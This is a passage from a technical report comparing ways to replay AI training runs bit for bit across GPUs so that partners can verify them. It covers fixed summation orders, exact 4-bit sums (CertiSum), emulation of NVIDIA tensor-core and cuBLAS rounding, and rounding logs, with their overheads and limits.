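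Even if a kernel's source code specifies the right order, the compiled kernel may not follow it. Yang and colleagues point out that the vendor's assembler, which turns the program into machine code, may regroup additions if it classifies the change as safe. Some programs are not fully compiled in advance, and the GPU driver finishes translating them into machine code when it loads them, so a driver update could change the bits of the result. The partners would also have to use fixed versions of the assembler and driver, or check the machine code.

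The most serious limit is that a fixed order only works if the basic operations round alike on every machine. Arun and colleagues state this assumption, and chose 32-bit numbers because more GPUs follow the IEEE 754 standard for them than for 16-bit ones. Rhyner and colleagues object that the assumption fails for the vendors' low-precision matrix units. OPEN-1B avoids this problem by giving the matrix units integers. A library that has to work across vendors must largely do without the matrix units for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which is presumably why RepOps was so slow in that format.

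## The view that the sums should be exact

The order of additions matters only because chips round along the way. If chips kept every digit of a sum and rounded once at the end, any two that added the same terms and used the same final rounding would get the same result, whatever order they added in. The partners would not have to prescribe an order or record how the original cluster split each sum, and a verifier could use whatever layout suited its own machines.

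### Exact sums in scientific computing

The simplest way to get an exact sum is to use a register so wide that no addition can lose a bit. For products of 64-bit numbers, the mathematician Kulisch proposed a register of 4,288 bits. Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues explain in *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (2016) that engineers long considered this impractical because it takes so much memory. Their library, ExBLAS, uses a few extra operations after each addition to recover the rounding error exactly, and keeps these errors in a short list in the chip's fastest memory. It uses the wide register only when the list runs out of room and for the final total. Even so, exact matrix multiplication took up to 12 times as long as the ordinary kind on an NVIDIA GPU and up to 16 times as long on an AMD one.

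Exact summation adds much less overhead for long lists than for matrix multiplication. *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) reports an overhead of less than 8% for large vectors. A chip adding up a long list spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it has arithmetic units free for the extra work. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, reuses each number many times and keeps those units busy.

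ReproBLAS sums aren't exact, but they are the same in any order. In *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) divide the range of possible magnitudes into fixed bins and cut each number into slices, one per bin. If the earlier contributions 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and −1.00 are split between a bin for multiples of 0.01 and another for multiples of 0.0001, the coarse bin adds up to 0 and the fine bin to 0.0080, whatever the order. To save space, ReproBLAS keeps only the highest bins, so it drops the same low digits every time. Adding a number takes about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise ones, compared with a single addition in an ordinary sum. In a 2015 talk, *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility*, Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens said that the work on each processor ran about eight times slower, and that matrix multiplication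 slowed down more. NVIDIA's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a similar accumulator that gives identical sums on different NVIDIA GPUs and takes 20% to 30% longer for large inputs, but it doesn't cover matrix multiplication.

Rounding the terms before adding them can take almost no extra time if it covers just one operation. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) applies it to the backward pass of attention, where ordinary kernels use atomic additions. The kernel computes an upper limit for the total, chooses a grid that fits it, rounds each contribution to the grid and adds the contributions as integers. On a grid of 0.001, the four numbers above become 1000, 4, 4 and −1000, which add up to 8 in any order. On an H100, this ran up to 1.05 times as fast as the fastest kernel without a repeatable order. But each contribution is a sum from a tensor core, so a chip that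 rounds differently might produce different integers.

The Ozaki scheme makes a chip's matrix units compute exactly. It cuts the inputs into slices short enough to multiply and add without rounding, then combines the partial results (*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, 2025). The work grows with the number of slices, because each slice of one matrix may have to be multiplied by each slice of the other. A newer version uses remainders instead. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) needed 59 multiplications of 4-bit matrices to imitate one 64-bit multiplication. That was still up to 83 times faster than the NVIDIA B300's built-in 64-bit arithmetic, which is very slow. But a training run doesn't need 64-bit accuracy, so the alternative to those 59 multiplications would be a single multiplication at lower precision.

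*AWE* (2026) uses 4-bit units to multiply integer matrices exactly. Rhyner and colleagues point out that because it sets its encoding in advance, it has to allow for the largest inputs that could occur. Their method, CertiSum, published in November 2026, uses the numbers that do occur.

### When a 4-bit sum is already exact

CertiSum relies on the fact that ordinary matrix units often don't round when their inputs are simple enough. In MXFP4, every number is one of 15 values times a scale shared by its block of 32 numbers. All 15 values are multiples of 0.5, so in units of half the scale their magnitudes are the integers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and no product of two exceeds 12 × 12 = 144.

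Scales differ between blocks, but half the smallest scale in a row can serve as the unit for the whole row, because every larger scale is a multiple of it. Call the resulting integers $a_k$ in one row and $b_k$ in the other. The matrix unit typically keeps its running total in 32-bit floating point, whose 24 significant bits can hold every integer up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. The dot product is therefore exact, whatever the order of addition, if

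$$T = \sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}.$$

The absolute values matter because large terms that later cancel can still cause a small term to be lost to rounding before they do, as in the earlier example with $2^{30}$. If the absolute values add up to less than $2^{24}$, every partial sum also stays below $2^{24}$ in magnitude.

For a row of 4,096 numbers, the worst case depends on how much the scales vary:

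| Largest scale in each row, relative to the smallest | Largest possible product | Upper limit for $T$ | Certain to be exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 12 × 12 = 144 | 589,824 | yes |
| 4 times | 48 × 48 = 2,304 | about 9.4 million | yes |
| 8 times | 96 × 96 = 9,216 | about 37.7 million | no |

Real rows are rarely that bad, because few of their numbers are at the maximum. When Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on web text, 99.2% of its matrix multiplication results met the condition.

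The argument also assumes that the chip's matrix unit never drops a bit for which the 32-bit total has room. Because these units cut off whatever lies too far below the largest term, they must keep at least 24 significant bits for the argument to hold. Mazumder and colleagues depend on much the same assumption and warn that vendors don't always document it. The assumption would fail on the 8-bit floating-point units of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which keep only 13 binary places. Rhyner and colleagues, who used AMD's MI350X, say that engineers should test the assumption on every platform. A partner state would have to test that chip itself, because the models that Khattak and colleagues published stop at the previous generation.

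### Checking the condition cheaply

Calculating $T$ for every result would take a second matrix multiplication, so CertiSum first tries a shortcut. While it converts a row to 4 bits, it records the sum of the magnitudes, $L$, the largest magnitude, $M$, and the sum of the squares, $Q$. For any two rows,

$$T \le \min\big\{L_a M_b,\; M_a L_b,\; \sqrt{Q_a Q_b}\big\}.$$

This row bound takes a few operations per result, however long the rows are. Suppose the scales vary eightfold in both rows of 4,096 numbers, as in the case above that could fail, but the magnitudes in row $a$ average 10. Then $L_a$ is 40,960 and $M_b$ is at most 96, so $T$ can't exceed about 3.9 million and the result is exact.

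The row bound is too high when the large numbers in one row meet small numbers in the other. For example, rows $a$ and $b$ might each have two blocks. In row $a$, the magnitudes in the first block add up to 1,000 with a maximum of 96, and those in the second add up to 10 with a maximum of 1. Row $b$ has the same blocks in the opposite order. For the whole rows, $L_a M_b$ is 1,010 × 96 = 96,960. Calculating it for each block and adding the results gives 1,000 × 1 + 10 × 96 = 1,960. CertiSum's block bound does this with blocks of 32, which takes a matrix multiplication with rows one thirty-second as long.

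If that fails too, CertiSum can remove all the minus signs and run the 4-bit multiplication again to get $T$ itself. This extra multiplication may round, but because it has no negative terms, its running total can't fall back below $2^{24}$ units after reaching it. Rounding therefore can't make an unsafe sum look safe. A margin of 1/128 covers the conversion of the result to 16 bits.

### Recomputing and merging

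CertiSum recomputes any result that fails all the checks, even though it may still be right. One method splits the sum into stretches short enough to pass the check and adds their totals exactly. Another adds the products in 64-bit floating point, which can hold integers up to $2^{53}$ exactly, after checking that they will fit. The last resort is a wide register of 18 32-bit words, similar to the one in ExBLAS. It can be much narrower than Kulisch's because 4-bit inputs cover a much smaller range.

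Ordinary 4-bit sums are usually exact when counted by result. In the forward pass of the transformer's linear layers, the ordinary matrix units handled 89% to 99% of the results, and CertiSum recorded repairs for fewer than 1% of those. But attention and nearly all weight gradients go straight to exact kernels, which do 46% to 68% of all the matrix arithmetic in the training step. A weight gradient sums over all the tokens in a batch, which probably makes the sum too long, and its scales too uneven, to pass the check often.

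GPUs that share a sum must not round their parts before combining them. If one GPU has a partial sum of $2^{24} + 1$ and another has $-2^{24}$, rounding the first to 32-bit floating point makes the total 0 instead of 1. CertiSum keeps the partial sums as integers in a common unit and first checks that their absolute values add up to less than the container's limit, which is $2^{31}$ for 32-bit integers and $2^{53}$ for 64-bit floating point. Within those limits the additions are exact, so a ring, a tree and recursive doubling all return the same total.

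### Keeping the terms the same

Exact addition helps only if every layout adds the same terms. In MXFP4, the largest number in a block of 32 determines the block's scale, and the scale determines how the other 31 numbers round. MXFP4 can store 0.5 with a scale of 1, but with a scale of 2 the smallest positive value is 1, so 0.5 rounds to 0 or 1. If each GPU formed blocks from its own share of a matrix, dividing the matrix differently could put a number in a block with different neighbours and change its value before any addition.

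CertiSum therefore assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the full matrix. A project can split the matrix between blocks but not within one. For example, four GPUs that share a row of 4,096 numbers get 1,024 each, or 32 blocks of 32. The rule also applies to tokens, so micro-batches and slices of a long text must end at multiples of 32.

Ordinary attention kernels break this kind of rule because when they rescale their totals depends on where the blocks of keys begin. CertiSum instead sets a reference for each query from blocks at fixed positions and ignores blocks of keys that fall too far below that reference. It sums the numerator and the denominator exactly and rounds only their quotient.

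Even with exact sums, some other details have to match. Exact addition can't make two vendors' exponentials agree. On the MI350X, Rhyner and colleagues used the chip's own exponential in attention after confirming that it led to the right 4-bit values. On NVIDIA's GB200, they picked the 4-bit value by comparing the input with a list of thresholds. Both chips used the same lookup tables for position encodings and for the activation function. Dividing each GPU's sum by the number of tokens would round it unless that number is a power of two, so the software has to divide after the GPUs have combined their sums. As with a fixed order of addition, every replay needs the same batches and the same random choices.

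### Identical training on two vendors' chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a finished language model with 8 billion parameters, for another 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. They used one GPU and four GPUs, and trained on web text and on computer code. With CertiSum, the loss was bit-for-bit identical at every step on both vendors' chips, while ordinary MXFP4 runs disagreed from the first step. The fingerprints from each step and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states also matched. A verifier could therefore have checked either vendor's run on the other's chips by comparing hashes.

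The four-GPU runs in this comparison were an easy case because no sum combined partial results from different GPUs. Each GPU computed complete results for its own rows and attention heads.

A separate test on AMD chips did split sums between GPUs. The run started on one GPU and changed its layout every 40 steps: to four GPUs with data parallelism, two with context parallelism, four with tensor parallelism, and two with data parallelism. Its loss matched that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run bit for bit at all 200 steps, and its checkpoints matched those of a one-GPU run that had paused at the same points. Rhyner and colleagues didn't report a run that both switched vendors and split its sums across GPUs. Their proofs cover that combination, but the partners in a joint project would need to see it work.

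### The added step time

For the larger inputs, typically 16,384 tokens per step, CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time of a training step, compared with a version of the same software without exact sums. For smaller inputs, it added 15.4% to 77.3%. Exact 4-bit training was nevertheless often faster than ordinary training in bfloat16. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the larger inputs:

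| Layout on AMD MI350X | Time per step with CertiSum | Compared with ordinary MXFP4 | Compared with ordinary bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 823 ms | 57% longer | 12% shorter |
| 4 GPUs, data parallelism | 1,024 ms | 16% longer | 3% shorter |
| 4 GPUs, tensor parallelism | 562 ms | 12% longer | 12% shorter |
| 4 GPUs, context parallelism | 540 ms | 39% longer | 9% shorter |

The low figure for tensor parallelism may be partly due to the two versions communicating differently and running at different clock speeds. With smaller inputs, tensor-parallel runs were 5% to 36% slower than bfloat16. Switching from web text to computer code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16% to 22%, mostly because CertiSum had to do more checking and exact arithmetic, and hardly changed the others. Rhyner and colleagues timed only the AMD chips.

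Even the 60% is far below the five- to sevenfold slowdown of OPEN-1B, though the two projects aren't directly comparable, since OPEN-1B ran on 48 GPUs and CertiSum has run on at most four. In a large cluster, the exact partial sums also have to travel over the network, and they can be larger than rounded ones. *In-Network Collective Operations* estimates that methods for reproducible sums add up to twice the data and computation.

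### What the original run would have to adopt

All of this works only if the original cluster trains in a suitable format and uses CertiSum from the start. The partners would have to replace the software for matrix multiplication, attention and gradient sums, and record that the replacement was switched on.

They would also have to accept 4-bit training, which is still fairly new. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, from June 2026, presents the company's first production-ready MXFP4 recipe. Some recipes, such as the one in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, round gradients up or down at random to avoid a bias, and a replay would have to reproduce every random choice on a different number of chips.

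Many NVIDIA users may prefer NVFP4, the company's own 4-bit format. It uses finer scales and blocks of 16 instead of 32, and *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that it preserves accuracy better in practice. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to work for NVFP4, because its scales are still small integers times powers of two, but it would need new checks and kernels. The sums would also have less room below the limit. A scale can contribute a factor of up to 15, so a number can be as large as 12 × 15 = 180 units and a product as large as 32,400. A row of 4,096 such products could reach 133 million, eight times the limit, even if all the scales were equal.

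MXFP6, a 6-bit format, has the same kind of scales as MXFP4 and would need similar adjustments. MXFP8 also fits the design, but Rhyner and colleagues expect far fewer of its sums to pass the check. In its common version, the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive value is 1/512. A single product can therefore be about 53 billion times the smallest product, which is over 3,000 times the limit. The exact kernels would then have to do much more of the work, and nobody has measured the overhead.

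The evidence is also thin for a run of frontier size. The 200 steps of the cross-vendor test covered about 820,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what OPEN-1B processed in a single step. The three models in the experiments had between 8 and 14 billion parameters and were all dense, so nobody has tried the method with expert parallelism. The bit-for-bit comparisons started from a model that had already finished its main training. The scales may well vary more early in a run from scratch, in which case the sums would still be correct but more of them would go to the slower kernels.

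## The view that the verifier should copy the original chips' rounding

Exact sums and a fixed order both require the original cluster to change its software before training starts. Alternatively, the cluster could keep its ordinary kernels, and the verifier could adapt to them. A chip's rounding follows rules, even if they are undocumented, and a verifier that has worked them out can emulate the rounding in software on other hardware. In another method, which requires no knowledge of the chip's design, the original cluster logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the verifier copies those choices.

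### Finding out how a tensor core adds

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, which reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. They studied a single tensor-core instruction, which adds 16 products to a running total for each entry of a small tile. They chose inputs whose results would reveal how the instruction performs this addition.

To find the order of addition, they set some of the 17 terms to large numbers, around a million, that cancel out, and the others to about a millionth. Then they repeat the calculation with zeros in place of the large numbers. If the two results have the same bits, the large numbers must have cancelled before any small number was added, so the tensor core adds those terms as a separate group. If the results differ, at least one small number was in the same sum as the large ones and lost its digits. On Ampere, the A100's generation,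 the results matched for only one group, the running total and the first eight products. The tensor core therefore adds those nine terms first, then adds the other eight products to the result. On Hopper, the H100's generation, it adds all 17 terms at once.

The test for internal width uses the products 1 and −1, which cancel, and a third product $2^{-c}$ that gets smaller until it vanishes from the result. The smallest one to survive was $2^{-24}$ on Ampere and $2^{-25}$ on Hopper. To find the rounding rule, Badash and colleagues then use third products that don't fit this width. The table gives them in units of $2^{-24}$, with the results that three common rules would produce:

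| Third product | Round to nearest | Round down | Truncate | Ampere's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only truncation fits all four results. Further tests cover subnormal numbers and whether the unit converts products to a standard form before adding them.

Badash and colleagues used these findings to build simulators of Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace (the L40S's generation) GPUs, covering 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications, and the researchers also report an exact match for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

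The simulators are very slow. One multiplication of that size took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An H100 at peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds, making it more than 300,000 times faster. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, a training step the size of OPEN-1B's would take one M4 Pro about half a year. Badash and colleagues describe their code as a baseline and leave a faster GPU version to future work. They say tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's ordinary cores, and an emulator needs several instructions per product, so even a good GPU version would probably take dozens of times as long as the original.

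They also write that a verifier only has to know which GPU did the original computation. That is true of a single instruction, but for a whole matrix multiplication the verifier also has to know the kernel, which determines which products go into which instruction and whether several processors share a sum. The tests avoided this problem because they compared the simulators with kernels that Badash and colleagues had written themselves.

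### Emulating a whole forward pass

Cankaya went further in June 2026 with an emulator that covers everything between a language model's input and its predictions. It runs on ordinary processors and reproduces Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. On an A100, the emulator matched a full forward pass bit for bit for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. In tests of parts of single layers on longer texts, the feed-forward part matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The attention part matched on an A100 in all 71 million intermediate numbers for a text of 4,000 tokens.

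Cankaya could use rules already published by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues for the matrix units, but had to copy other operations too. To copy NVIDIA's circuit for exponentials, Cankaya ran it on every possible 32-bit input and saved the outputs in a 4 GB file. In the normalisation layers, the order in which threads combine their partial sums depends on the version of PyTorch. In FlashAttention, NVIDIA's compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition from two separate functions into one instruction, so the emulator has to round once where the source code suggests rounding twice.

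The emulator also has to match the kernel cuBLAS would use for each matrix size. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these choices, but cuBLAS has a function that returns them, so they can be catalogued in advance on the GPU for the emulator to look up. This failed in one case, a 100-token text on an H100. cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't model, and 38% of the numbers in one multiplication's output differed. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens or more, and training batches are much larger than that, so it may not matter much in practice.

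A verifier using such an emulator must know the GPU model, the exact software versions, the layout, the weights and the batch size of every pass. Most of these stay the same throughout a run, so recording them adds very little work for the original cluster.

Cankaya doesn't report the emulator's speed, but estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much computing power as the plain arithmetic. Hawkeye's timings suggest that the factor could be far higher. Its emulation ran at about 3 billion operations per second, whereas the server processor in Cankaya's estimate has a peak of 27 trillion. Part of that gap comes from Hawkeye's smaller processor and unoptimised code. Cankaya was also considering spot checks on a model's answers, where a few thousand samples can expose someone who misreports one record in a thousand. A partner state looking for one altered training step would have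 to emulate far more.

### Recovering the order inside cuBLAS

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues showed how to recover cuBLAS's order of addition without seeing its code. They record the order in a "descriptor", which lists how many products one matrix instruction adds, whether the instruction's result is rounded an extra time as it enters the running total, and whether a short leftover stretch is added first or last. For sums shared by several processors or threads, it also lists where the sum is split and in what formats the chip stores and adds the partial results. It omits settings that affect only speed, such as tile size. Two kernels with the same descriptor should return the same bits.

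To locate the cuts, Yang and colleagues use three numbers and fill the rest of the sum with zeros. They put a tiny number, $r = 2^{-15}$, at position 0, and 1,024 and −1,024 at two neighbouring positions further along. A 32-bit running total of 1,024 has no room for $r$, so $r$ survives only if the two large numbers cancel without meeting it. On a GB300, moving the pair along the sum of 576 products that cuBLAS cuts into three stretches of 192 gave these results:

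| Position of 1,024 (−1,024 comes next) | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 191 | 0 | 1,024 is in the same stretch as $r$ and absorbs it |
| 192 to 382 | $r$ | the pair cancels within the second stretch |
| 383 | 0 | the pair straddles a cut, so 1,024 absorbs $r$ when the chip adds the stretches |
| 384 onwards | $r$ | the pair cancels within the third stretch |

cuBLAS has only a limited number of ways to handle matrices, whatever their size, so Yang and colleagues could put the descriptors in a table for each combination of chip generation and library version.

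They then wrote their own kernels that follow the descriptors. They tested these on a GB300 with 110,813 random matrix sizes in 16-bit format, using ten sets of inputs for each, and the results matched cuBLAS bit for bit in all but 60 cases. All 60 were caused by a cuBLAS bug that leaves out the last few products in certain very long sums. In one test, a sum of 8,648 ones came to 8,640. Tests on the GB200 and H100 also found no mismatches apart from those caused by this bug. The H100 result probably closes the gap in Cankaya's emulator.

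A verifier would have to copy the bug too, because software that added all the products would not match an honest run. Yang and colleagues worked out exactly when the bug occurs. On an H100, their rule correctly predicted the outcome of about 1.5 million multiplications for each of two library versions.

Their kernels run on the GPU, so they are far faster than Hawkeye's simulators. For multiplications large enough to keep the chip busy, they reached 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. However, each comparison ran both programs on the same chip. A descriptor doesn't refer to any particular machine, and Yang and colleagues expect it to work on others, but they lacked the resources to test this.

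A different chip following the descriptor would add numbers in the same order but might round differently inside its matrix unit. The descriptor treats the sum within one instruction as exact, which causes no problems when both kernels run on the same chip. A verifier with AMD chips would have to combine the descriptor with a model of the tensor core like Hawkeye's, which is slow. Replay might be much easier between some NVIDIA generations. The H100 and B200 add 16-bit products in the same way, so a verifier with B200s might be able to replay the matrix multiplications of an H100 run at close to full speed, although nobody appears to have tried it.

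Many training programs also use compiler-generated kernels instead of cuBLAS's. For these, Yang and colleagues wrote two programs that check whether two compiled kernels always give the same bits, one for NVIDIA's code and one for AMD's. In tests of 51,152 compiled versions on a GB300, the NVIDIA program never labeled two kernels equivalent when their outputs differed. It often labels equivalent kernels as different, especially attention kernels, and neither program can compare NVIDIA code with AMD code. The NVIDIA program could still help a verifier with a newer NVIDIA chip check that a replacement kernel gives the same bits as the original.

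### What emulation lacks for training

Cankaya's emulator covers only the forward pass. The backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, which the cuBLAS tables should cover, but attention and normalisation have separate backward kernels, and nobody has published emulators for those. Some of these kernels use atomic additions, which no emulator could reproduce because their order isn't recorded. The original developer would have to avoid those kernels, which seems a modest demand because some developers already do. Yang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's engineers gave each of the GPU's processors its own buffer in the backward pass of their V4 model and then added the buffers in a fixed order.

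Collective operations are also missing. Cankaya leaves all-reduce out of scope, and Badash and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. Donaghy and colleagues have an audit program that repeats a cluster's gradient sum on a single device, but their cluster added the gradients in an order they had fixed in advance. For an ordinary run, somebody would have to write a similar program for NCCL's rings and trees, and for any switches that add gradients.

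An original cluster with AMD chips would pose further problems. Khattak and colleagues modelled the matrix instructions of three AMD generations and found no mismatch in 10 million sets of random inputs. But nobody seems to have reconstructed AMD's matrix libraries, as Yang and colleagues did for cuBLAS, or emulated a whole model on AMD chips. For Google's TPUs, not even instruction models are public.

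Small errors in these models would matter too. Khattak and colleagues point out that targeted tests can only find features that somebody thought to look for. An earlier study concluded that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds 16-bit products, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds them exactly. Random tests help, but Hawkeye's included only 100,000 multiplications of 16 × 16 tiles, while a training step the size of OPEN-1B's contains over 5 trillion. A simulator that got one tile in a billion wrong would make thousands of errors in that step. The hashes would then not match, which would look like tampering until someone traced the fault.

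### Logging the doubtful cases

Srivastava and colleagues proposed rounding logs in 2024 so that a verifier wouldn't need to know how the original chip works. (Srivastava and Boneh later helped build Hawkeye.) The trainer computes each layer in higher precision than the model needs, for example 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds the result to the lower precision before the next layer. This removes most of the disagreement between two chips, but it fails when their results land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

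Suppose that the lower precision can represent only whole numbers. The boundaries then lie at 0.5 and 1.5. In the diagram, T is the trainer's result and V is the verifier's:

```
0             0.5             1             1.5             2
|--------------:--------------|--------------:--------------|
             V   T          T   V
```

On the left, the trainer gets 0.55 and rounds up to 1, while the verifier gets 0.45 and rounds down to 0. If the trainer has logged "up", the verifier can correct its result to 1. On the right, the trainer gets 0.95 and the verifier gets 1.05, so both round to 1 without using the log. But if the trainer had also logged "up" here, the verifier would have rounded 1.05 up to 2.

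The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its result $x$ is more than a threshold $\tau$ away from the number it rounds to:

$$|x - \text{round}(x)| > \tau.$$

Otherwise it logs "ignore". With a threshold of 0.25, the trainer logs "up" for 0.55, which moves by 0.45, and "ignore" for 0.95, which moves by only 0.05. If $\epsilon$ is the spacing of the representable numbers and $d$ is the largest difference between two honest results, the rule always works when

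$$d \le \tau < \frac{\epsilon}{2} - d.$$

The lower limit prevents wrong corrections, and the upper limit ensures the trainer logs every doubtful case. Both can hold only if $d$ is less than a quarter of the spacing. Srivastava and colleagues give looser conditions, $d < \epsilon$ and $d < 2\tau$, which are not quite enough. For example, with a spacing of 1, a threshold of 0.3 and a difference of 0.5, the trainer could get 0.65 and log "up", and the verifier could get 1.15 and wrongly round up to 2.

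Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees such small differences. If terms of around a billion cancel and leave about 0.001, the error of a 64-bit sum can be roughly a thousand times the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 0.001. The verifier's result would then be many representable numbers away from the trainer's, and an entry of "up" or "down" could not correct it. The experiments suggest that differences can come close to the limit. For convolutions, an operation common in image models, Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold at 0.305 of the spacing, based on cases in which two GPUs had rounded differently. This implies that two honest results had differed by about a fifth of the spacing, when the rule allows less than a quarter.

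### Exact replication on three GPUs

The method nevertheless worked in every test. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare's works. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti, and every pair produced identical models. The models diverged when the rounding did not follow the log.

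Random numbers needed separate treatment. With the same seed, PyTorch produced the same random numbers on different GPUs only for lists of up to 40,960 values. Dropout needed longer lists, which differed between GPUs, so Srivastava and colleagues built them from shorter ones.

On average, the verifier made only about 25 corrections per training step for ResNet-50 and about 21 for GPT-2. But the trainer can't know in advance which entries the verifier will need, so it has to log one for every number it rounds. GPT-2 required about 92 million entries per step, of which the verifier used roughly one in four million. Each entry has three possible values, so five fit into one byte, which reduced GPT-2's log from 92 MB to 22 MB per step. Compression and coarser rounding reduced it further to 18 MB.

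Even so, the logs would be enormous for a large run. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so the log took up about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the logs for OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens would take up about 16 petabytes, and a larger model also has more numbers to log per token. Arun and colleagues also criticise the size of the logs, but they mistakenly attribute them to a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was less than a tenth of that size, which makes their criticism stronger.

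Coarser rounding could reduce the need for logs. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped the last five or more binary digits of the 32-bit numbers, the verifier needed no corrections, and the image classifier's accuracy didn't change. Longer runs might still need corrections, because a result can fall close to a rounding boundary.

The time per step looks more encouraging at first:

| | Without rounding or logging | Trainer | Verifier |
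|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 s | 28 s | 31 s |
| GPT-2 | 8 s | 11 s | 13.5 s |

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. But eight seconds is very long for 512 tokens and a model this small, which suggests that the baseline also used 64-bit arithmetic. If so, the slowdown relative to normal training would be much larger. *TAO* (2025), which proposes checking results within error limits instead, describes the performance overhead and engineering effort of such exact methods as "non-trivial" but gives no figure of its own.

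A joint project would prefer to compute its sums in 32 bits and round the results to 16, because ordinary training does this anyway and the rounding would add no overhead. But errors in 32-bit sums are much larger relative to the spacing of 16-bit numbers than errors in 64-bit sums are relative to the spacing of 32-bit numbers, so the verifier would need many more corrections and the rule would fail more often. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test this combination.

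### Could the trainer choose its roundings?

A rounding log gives the trainer some control over the verifier's result. Srivastava and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the verifier will use. It could find the $n$ places where the verifier's result will lie close to a boundary and choose either direction at each of them. That gives

$$2^n$$

possible models, or about a million for a single step with 20 such places. The trainer could then pick the one it likes best.

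They reply that the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. The choices are also few and small. The average distance between the weights of models trained on different GPUs was 1.1, compared with 133 for models that saw the same data in a different order. They argue that a client who would accept any order of the data is unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its rounding. They add that the effects of deliberately chosen roundings need more research.

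This is reassuring about accidental differences, but less so for a joint project, whose members will have agreed on one order of the data so that nobody can choose a convenient one. The distance of 1.1 is also an average over honest runs, and a trainer that searched for a particular effect might achieve more with changes of the same size.

The published procedure also has a gap. The security argument assumes that the verifier copies the trainer's choice only near a boundary, but in the pseudocode the verifier follows the log wherever it contradicts the verifier's own rounding. A trainer could log "down" for 0.9, and the verifier would change its result from 1 to 0. In the GPT-2 experiment, a dishonest trainer could have shifted almost any of the 92 million logged numbers per step this way, instead of about 20. The verifier can close the gap by rejecting every correction where its own result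 isn't close to a boundary. It should also raise an alarm if a step needs far more corrections than honest runs do.

All the experiments used one GPU at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work. In principle, a cluster could add its gradients in higher precision, round the totals and log the doubtful ones, as the method does with other results. Nobody seems to have published such an extension. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, cites only the original paper for this method. Until someone tests the method on a cluster, a partner state can't assume that the differences between two large layouts would stay below a quarter of the spacing.

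## The view that replay belongs on the same type of hardware

Emulation and rounding logs are both ways to make one chip reproduce another chip's results. A partner state could avoid this problem by replaying the run on the same kind of chip that did the training. The matrix units would then round the same way, and with the same software and layout, the libraries would normally pick the same kernels. People who hold this view accept that vendors' chips differ but think replay can avoid those differences, so they would concentrate on getting every member access to the right machines.

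### Separate cards with identical results

Before building an emulator, a verifier might check how well ordinary GPUs agree with each other. Cankaya did this on cards from two cloud companies, running trained language models with standard software and all deterministic settings off. Two A100s from different companies, with different connectors, returned the same bits. Manufacturing defects don't prevent such matches, because NVIDIA disables processors until every card of a given model has the same number. The server A100, for example, has 108 of its 128 processors active.

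Cankaya also compared seven NVIDIA products, running one model with 7 billion parameters ten times on each. The table shows the distance between the model's internal values on different chips, where 0 means no difference at all:

| | A100 (two versions) | A40 | H100 (two versions) and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (two versions) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
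| H100 (two versions) and H200 | | | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | | | | 0 |

A verifier with H200s could apparently check a computation run on H100s. But the A40's results differed from the A100's, although both chips belong to the Ampere generation. The L40S's results also differed from the A100's, although the two chips' tensor cores add 16-bit products in the same way. The software probably used different kernels on these chips. Matching tensor cores are therefore not enough, and partners who want to substitute a related chip should test the whole computation.

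Even on the same type of card, results changed with the batch size, the degree of tensor parallelism and major library updates. Batch size did not affect the results for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. This is encouraging for training, because each micro-batch usually contains at least that many tokens. Cankaya also got identical results when repeating a run with mixture-of-experts models split across several GPUs, using texts of around 120,000 tokens.

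All these tests used models that were already trained. In training, atomic additions in the backward pass can make results vary even on identical cards, so the original run has to avoid them from the start.

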